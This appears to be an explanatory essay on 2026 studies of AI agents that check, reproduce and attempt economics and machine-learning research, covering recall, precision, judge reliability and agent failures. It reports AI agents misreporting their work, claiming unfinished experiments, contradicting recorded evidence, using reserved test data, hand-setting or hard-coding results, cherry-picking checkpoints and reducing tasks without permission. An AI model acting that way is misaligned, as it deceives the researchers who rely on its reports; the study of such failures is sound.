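An automated checker looks for problems in the paper itself, usually without new data. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, did this for 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals, while many earlier studies of reproducibility covered only dozens or hundreds. In their workflow, a language model attempts to rerun each article's calculations using its data and code, and compares the output with the published findings.

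A discrepancy is a difference between the two. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their online appendices, or 78% of the total.

The paper discloses that Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, and that Anthropic does not endorse the results. The tie is a reason for some caution, since Anthropic benefits if language models look useful to economists, but it doesn't show that the count is wrong. The team plans to release the workflow, which would let others test it.

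The 78% is easy to misread as an error rate for economics. An article contains so many numbers that even rare discrepancies will affect most articles. The 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues studied had about 300 table cells each. If one number in 200 differed from the published value, and the differences were independent, the share of such papers with at least one discrepancy would be

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

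A discrepancy can have several causes. The authors may have mistyped a number or posted a later version of their data than the one they used. A new version of a statistics program can give slightly different digits. The workflow may also be wrong. For example, it may pick the wrong number from its own output, as GPT-5.4 did on a CORE-Bench task. Schwartz and colleagues indirectly acknowledge this risk by describing reproduction of the results as a check on whether the workflow interprets the original code correctly.

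The total of 3,460 is best read as a count of articles that deserve a closer look, because it does not separate these causes or show how many discrepancies would change an article's conclusion. It is provisional, since Schwartz and colleagues are still improving the workflow and have more computing to do for the appendices.

Some evidence suggests that the workflow often understands the code. In 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy, sometimes by replacing an approximation with an exact formula. That would be hard without understanding the original code's purpose.

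In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. This could be a serious weakness in some of those articles, but percentage changes mean little when an estimate is close to zero. If an estimated effect of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.05, and removing one person changes the estimate to −0.01, the change is 200%, yet neither estimate shows a clear effect.

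### What human checkers found

People who check economics papers report fewer problems. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), an earlier report on the large robustness project described at the start, covered 110 papers in economics and political science. Over 85% of the results were fully reproducible from the original materials, but the human teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages.

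These two figures are compatible because a faulty program gives the same wrong answer each time. If the psychologists in the sleep study had forgotten to exclude the 20 people who failed the attention check, anyone who reran their code would get the published 6.6 hours, and that number would be wrong. To find such a mistake, a checker has to read the code and compare it with the method described in the paper.

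Whether a result can be reproduced also depends on which data the attempt starts from. Human teams that tried to reproduce articles in the journal *Psychological Science* found 58.2% fully reproducible from the final data, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The final data already reflect decisions such as whom to exclude. A team starting from the raw data has to repeat those decisions, which gives more chances for a mismatch.

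These rates are not directly comparable with the 78%, because the samples differ and a human team probably won't compare every number in an appendix. Still, the difference suggests that many of the workflow's flags concern details that human checkers would ignore or never reach.

*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes *The Economist*'s account of a check it ran with Refine, a company that verifies research. Refine randomly chose 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, had several leading AI models review them, and had a person look over the serious errors. The review flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had at least one grave error. Other issues included questions of interpretation and tables that did not match the text.

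Combining people and AI does not automatically improve judgments of whether a published claim holds. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers assessed the reproducibility of social-science studies with different amounts of help from a language model. The assisted teams did no better than the teams without AI. The experiment predates the models of late 2026, so the result may no longer hold.

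### Recall and precision

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how many known errors each checker could find in a benchmark of papers. They built the benchmark, along with a list of error types called CRED, because their project had used AI to write 1,000 economics papers about the effects of public policies, too many for people to review by hand.

The share found is called recall:

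recall = real errors flagged / all real errors

Eighteen months earlier, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex found 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

Recall says nothing about false alarms. A checker that flagged every sentence in every paper would have a recall of 100%, and it would be as useless as the agent that always says yes. The other half of the picture is precision:

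precision = real errors flagged / all flags

If a set of papers contains 100 errors, and a checker raises 300 flags of which 99 are right, its recall is 99% and its precision is 33%. The 201 false flags waste readers' time, or damage an author's reputation if someone publishes them unchecked.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also had an expert judge the findings to measure precision, but only for the older Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure for the model with 99% recall.

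Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a tenth of the 4,452 economics articles contain a serious error, and a checker flags 99% of those but also a fifth of the sound ones. It would flag about 441 faulty articles and 801 sound ones, so only a little over a third of the flagged articles would have a serious error. If half of all the articles were faulty, about 83% of the flagged articles would have one.

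### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are useful because the tester knows where they are. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper, so a checker's recall can't be calculated directly. Experts can judge whether each of the checker's flags is right, but this gives only its precision.

A planted error may also be easier to find than a real one. Suppose a tester changes the average in the sleep study's abstract from 7.0 to 6.6 hours. The results table still shows 7.0, so a checker can spot the conflict just by reading. If the psychologists had really forgotten their exclusions, the abstract, the table and the code's output would all show 6.6. The checker would have to notice that the average covers 100 people when it should cover 80. A careful tester can plant this kind of error too, by changing the analysis and everything that follows from it, but this takes more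 work.

The tester can also plant only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott write that CRED does not cover every possible error and that they expect to revise it. Even when the list includes the right category, a checker may need a fact that is not in the paper. For example, catching mixed-up party codes may require knowing that 200 stands for Democrat in a particular file.

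The 99% also comes from papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper has several, as real papers usually do. According to Cowen's excerpt from *The Economist*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran a checker on the 1,000 AI-written papers, and it found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842. The true number with a severe error could be higher if the checker missed a larger share of errors in these papers than in the single-error test, or lower if many of its flags were false alarms.

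The checkers' stated confidence does not help much with this uncertainty. If a checker were well calibrated, nine out of ten findings it gave 90% confidence would be right. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the confidence scores too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person can safely skip.

Publishing an unchecked list of alleged errors can do harm. Kelkar (2026) describes a recent example in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*. An anonymous author had two agents, one based on Claude and one on ChatGPT, redo the analysis in papers by two economists, and had a third agent check the results. According to Kelkar, the author posted a summary of the alleged problems but no data or code. One of the economists objected publicly. Without the agents' code, readers cannot tell whether a discrepancy comes from the original papers or from the agents. The third agent's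 check adds little assurance, because language models can share the same mistakes.

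## Machine-learning research: from reproducing a figure to answering an open question

The agents in the earlier cases ran on general-purpose models. If their conceptual errors come partly from a lack of practice, a developer could train a model to reproduce results and reward it for getting the science right. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent this way on machine-learning papers, and it outperformed two leading models of the time. It is less clear that skill at reproduction carries over to new research. Agents given an open question have mostly written poor papers, although agents given a fixed goal and a score to improve have beaten human experts.

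### One hidden figure per task

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graded them against rubrics written with the papers' authors. The best agent received 21% of the available credit.

Falck and colleagues built Replica, a set of 310 much smaller tasks drawn from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. Each task is to reproduce one figure. The agent gets the paper with that figure redacted, and has an hour, internet access and a seventh of a graphics card. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 held-out tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as weather forecasting and chemistry.

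Many of the original experiments would take far longer than an hour, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the paper's claim. This is closer to re-implementation at a reduced scale than to replication, the term Falck and colleagues use. To design the smaller version, the agent has to understand what the figure is meant to show. If the figure shows that a method improves with more training data, the agent can use smaller datasets, but it still needs several sizes, because results from a single size can't show the trend.

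### A rubric for every figure

A smaller experiment won't reproduce the published numbers, so a program cannot grade it by checking for a match. Claude Opus 4.7 reads each paper without the hidden figure and writes a rubric for that task. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, then judges the result. It has ten minutes to inspect the agent's code and trace and to compare the agent's figure with the original.

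The judge scores each of five criteria from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. The criteria are how closely the figure resembles the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted with integrity. The third criterion is the most direct check for conceptual errors, but it makes up only a fifth of the total, so an agent could in principle get zero on it and still score 0.8.

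To see whether the judge agrees with people, Falck and colleagues had 19 experts rank six attempts at a task from best to worst, for ten tasks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six attempts make 15 pairs. If two rankings agree on 9 pairs and disagree on 6, tau is (9 − 6)/15, or 0.2. The judge's agreement with the experts was close to that, at 0.19. A simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task scored 0.15, and the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.30.

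These figures are low partly because Falck and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which the two judges disagreed. Where the judges disagreed, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), the company's announcement of the work, presents this study as validating that the judge captures experts' research taste, which is a generous reading. Two runs of the judge agreed at 0.66, so the study shows more clearly that the judge is consistent, which matters a lot for training.

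### How Faraday learned

Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. It reads the paper, plans the experiments and delegates all the programming to Codex, which ran a small GPT-5.4 model for most of Faraday's training and GPT-5.5 at the end.

Faraday makes eight attempts at each task, and the judge scores each attempt three times to reduce noise. Training compares each attempt's score with the average of the other seven. If one attempt scores 0.75 and the others average 0.55, training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in that attempt, in proportion to the difference of 0.20. If an attempt scores below the average of the others, training makes its choices less likely.

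An hour-long attempt contains many choices, most of which have little to do with the score. The judge therefore also marks the steps that mattered most, and these get a larger adjustment. When Falck and colleagues removed this feature late in training, the model's performance collapsed after about 50 rounds. The full training took 659 rounds of ten tasks each, with more than 50,000 attempts in total.

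### What the training improved

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks. If the three agents were equally good, each would score highest on about a third of the tasks. Faraday's average score on the held-out tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

The held-out result is the more reliable one, since Faraday had practised each training task about 27 times. The untrained Qwen model that Faraday started from, with the same scaffold and coding tool, did worst of all the agents, so the gain must come from the training. Prompting did not produce a similar gain. Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite the instructions for GPT-5.5 over 24 rounds, but the scores hardly changed, even though the final version named the specific failures.

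A more serious doubt is that Faraday was trained to satisfy the same judge that measured its improvement. In a blind comparison, people ranked Faraday's attempt above both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. But Falck and colleagues chose only tasks on which the judge already put Faraday well ahead, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't show how Faraday compares on the average task.

On the training tasks, Faraday's lead came from running more thorough experiments, reproducing the claims better and drawing figures closer to the originals. It only matched Claude on faithfulness to the paper's method, the criterion closest to conceptual error. Training therefore brought a small, weak model up to Claude's level on that criterion, but there is no evidence yet that it can take a model further.

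### A network that had to learn

Falck and colleagues describe Faraday as more scientifically principled than its rivals. An example is an attempt to reproduce a figure from a 2002 paper on long short-term memory networks, which process a sequence step by step while keeping a memory of what came before. The figure shows that such a network can learn to produce a regular on-off signal.

In both Faraday's and GPT-5.5's attempts, the network at first failed to learn the signal. Faraday's coding tool tried to fix this by setting the network's connections by hand, but Faraday stopped it and worked out a training procedure that succeeded. GPT-5.5, working alone, chose starting values that pushed the network towards the desired signal, added training goals for the same purpose, and then picked a saved version of the network that happened to show the result.

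Both agents could produce similar figures, but the paper claims that the network *learns* the timing. A network with hand-set connections shows only that such a network can produce the signal. The same mistake appears in an attempt to reproduce a paper about an agent that acquires skills by exploring a game. The figure tests whether those skills help with new tasks, but Claude wrote the skills into the library itself, so none of the skills in its experiment were learned.

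These tasks have the largest gaps in Faraday's favour, so they show the difference most clearly but are not typical. Authors from four of the papers also looked at Faraday's work. They praised some of it, but one thought the problem Faraday had selected was "probably too easy".

### Papers that never existed

As a first test of whether this skill extends to new research, Falck and colleagues had Claude invent 20 variants of ten papers. Half of the variants kept the claim and changed the dataset, while the other half kept the setting and changed the claim, usually to its opposite. Faraday beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20.

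This is hard to interpret as innovation. In one variant, the claim is that a correction step in Adam, a popular training method, is unnecessary, but the real paper found that leaving it out can make training unstable. If the real paper is right, an honest experiment may contradict the invented figure, and an agent could score well by finding conditions under which the false claim appears to hold. Falck and colleagues caution that they never validated the judge on such tasks, and that a larger task set would need judges that can recognise when a result does not hold up.

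### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead used real questions, the central ones from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. An agent tried to answer each question, and the original researchers reviewed the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

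One paper is about whether researchers can break down a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop when new data differ from the old, and the task was to detect that drop without knowing the right answers for the new data.

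The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for graphics cards. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did not.

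The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own first ideas. The persona agent also found that a model can pick up the style of a misaligned model without its harmful behaviour, which its reviewer considered significant.

### Five failures in the traces

Kirgis and colleagues say one cause of failure is poor judgement about what makes good research. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, dropped each after testing it on artificially altered data, and concluded that no signal inside the model could do better than outside methods. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried do not work either. The individual test results were therefore probably right, but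 the agent drew too broad a conclusion from them.

The persona agent trained a model on text with a certain trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model that had merely picked up some cheerful words would score well. The reviewer, David Africa, called this measure "weak and potentially circular". This conceptual error resembles those in the reproduction cases, except that nobody could catch it by comparing the result with a published number.

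The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Reviews from another AI agent and from outside reviewing tools included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. This doesn't show that it can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

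In a related failure, neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent had dismissed all six approaches within 14 hours and had more than 100 hours left, which it spent on a paper about why the task could not be done. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to decline.

Both agents used their resources badly. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.

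Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when one method gave some positive results. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding its nine-page limit.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, most of these failures recurred, although the new agent did find a dataset with real rather than artificial changes. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

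### Which failures need an open question

| Failure | In the shadow evaluations | In reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement about evidence | Rejected ideas after weak tests | Less room for it, since the paper fixes the claim and the test |
| Uncreative response to criticism | Added caveats | Less room for it, since the paper supplies the design |
| No fresh start | Kept the same approach for days | Partly, when an agent keeps adjusting the wrong part of a calculation |
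| Bad use of resources | Left more than half the budget unspent | Yes, as when o3 used ten minutes of its six hours |
| Instruction drift | Exceeded the page limit | Yes, as when physics agents hard-coded results against the rules |

The last two failures could occur in any long task, whatever the question, and better scaffolds or training might reduce them without making agents better scientists. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build other agents, offers some evidence of improvement. In its tasks, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 planned around the deadline, for instance by timing the stages of a training run so that the run finished in time.

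Poor judgement about evidence is harder to fix with a better scaffold. Reproduction tests measure it only weakly, because an agent can do very well by faithfully carrying out an experiment someone else designed. Replica's reduced experiments require a little judgement about evidence, because the agent has to decide what it can leave out.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. In the accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan also write that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI automating its own research, which could have influenced the study. They invited collaborators with other views, some of whom attribute the failures to faulty reasoning or fixation on an early idea rather than a lack of creativity. The low scores seem fairly reliable, since the AI reviews were mostly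 negative too.

### A hundred and thirty-five follow-up papers

*Into the Unknown*, a project led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested more agents on more questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 papers cover quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials as well as machine learning. Each scientist listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet, and the agents saw all of these in advance. The agents also had the original code and data and unlimited time, and they could return to their work up to five times.

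Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed the check for integrity. The categories overlap:

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper's description does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used data reserved for the final test | 23 |
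| The paper misreports the results of the method it compares against | 15 |
| The paper presents typed-in results as computed | 2 |

A paper fails if it misses a single item. The items include whether each reported value traces back to a recorded output and whether the described method matches the code, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up on the same papers. The strict standard explains little of the result. If a paper needed to pass only 90% of the items, 31 papers would pass instead of 21.

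The total doesn't show how much the agents differed. Six of them failed on all 15 papers, while the other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, together failed in 24 of 45 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did best, with four failures, but it was also the judge, so its lead deserves some caution.

The scientific results were also poor. In 83 papers, the agent missed the scientist's targets. Nobody had tried these follow-ups before, so some targets may be impossible to meet, and there are no human attempts to compare with. Many papers also failed for clerical reasons, such as a missing log or a plan without a timestamp.

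### How an agent comes to claim work it never did

An agent can make a false claim without fabricating anything, although Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as not honest. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, and based it on the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent accepted this even though four planned experiments had never started.

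This is the circular checking that reviewers found in physics, where an agent's test shares the fault it is meant to detect. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the traces and found overly lenient checking in 58. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and continued anyway, and in 21 it reduced the task without permission. The sample seems to come from an earlier round with seven agents, so it may leave out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents that did best on integrity.

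Among papers by the same agent, those that took longer were no better. This suggests that the unspent budgets in the shadow evaluations were more a result of the agents' failures than a cause of them, because an agent that wrongly believes it has finished would not use extra time.

The two projects' findings seem to conflict on whether agents report their results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, meaning that the agents did not hide or misrepresent results to make their conclusions more compelling. But all 15 papers by the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed Lee and colleagues' check.

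Much of this difference probably comes from what each project counted. A paper that describes one method and uses another fails the integrity check even if nobody meant to deceive. Nguyen found such a mismatch in the TabPFN paper, which gives two incompatible accounts of how its alarm works. The instructions also differed. Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five results that the helpers had invented or misreported. This suggests that better checking can prevent some false claims.

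### Choosing experiments better than experts

The best evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which is designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results, separately from how well it programs. The model under test therefore only describes experiments, and a second agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back.

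The eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model and modelling human preferences. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one powerful graphics card. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coding agent and the same budget. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

They express the result as a compute multiplier:

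multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed for the same score

If the expert used all 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it would typically match a 40-hour expert result in about 17 hours. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. With only eight tasks, the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but excluding it for everyone barely changes the result.

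The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have been doubling only about every 15 months. The models' speed at reaching a given result is therefore improving faster than their ability to reach new ones.

This doesn't contradict the shadow evaluations, because the tasks differ in what the model has to decide. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and success is measured by a number. The model sees a score on practice data after each submission, so if it chooses an experiment badly, it soon sees that its score isn't improving. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately built tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check, and they note that this may overstate how far research judgement has been automated. The persona agent had to decide for itself whether counting words was a good measure of cheerfulness,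 and it had no score to show that it had decided wrongly.

The age of the models also matters, since Opus 5.5 is newer than the Opus 4.8 used in the shadow evaluations. But in *Into the Unknown*, Opus 5.5 passed the integrity check on only 4 of 15 papers and did not meet all the conditions on any paper. So the same model can choose experiments more efficiently than experts and still fail to produce a trustworthy paper.

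### Help with research inside OpenAI

AI companies also report that agents help with the companies' research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI's 81-page document about GPT-5.6 does not mention this contribution.

This is real work at a leading laboratory, so it is more relevant to practice than a benchmark is. But OpenAI has an interest in showing progress, and it is unclear how much of the work the model did on its own.

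Helping with a project also differs from a shadow evaluation because OpenAI's researchers had presumably already decided which model to train and why, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to make such decisions themselves. Finishing a whole project is much harder than helping with parts of it. If a project needed five tasks, and an agent had an independent 50% chance of completing each, it would complete all five without help only about 3% of the time. In practice, a researcher can check and correct each result before moving on, so agents can speed up research considerably even if they rarely finish a project alone.

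Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models. If agents built on the newer models still reject good ideas on weak evidence, the difficulty is probably inherent to open questions. If they do not, much of what the first two papers revealed was a weakness of mid-2026 models.
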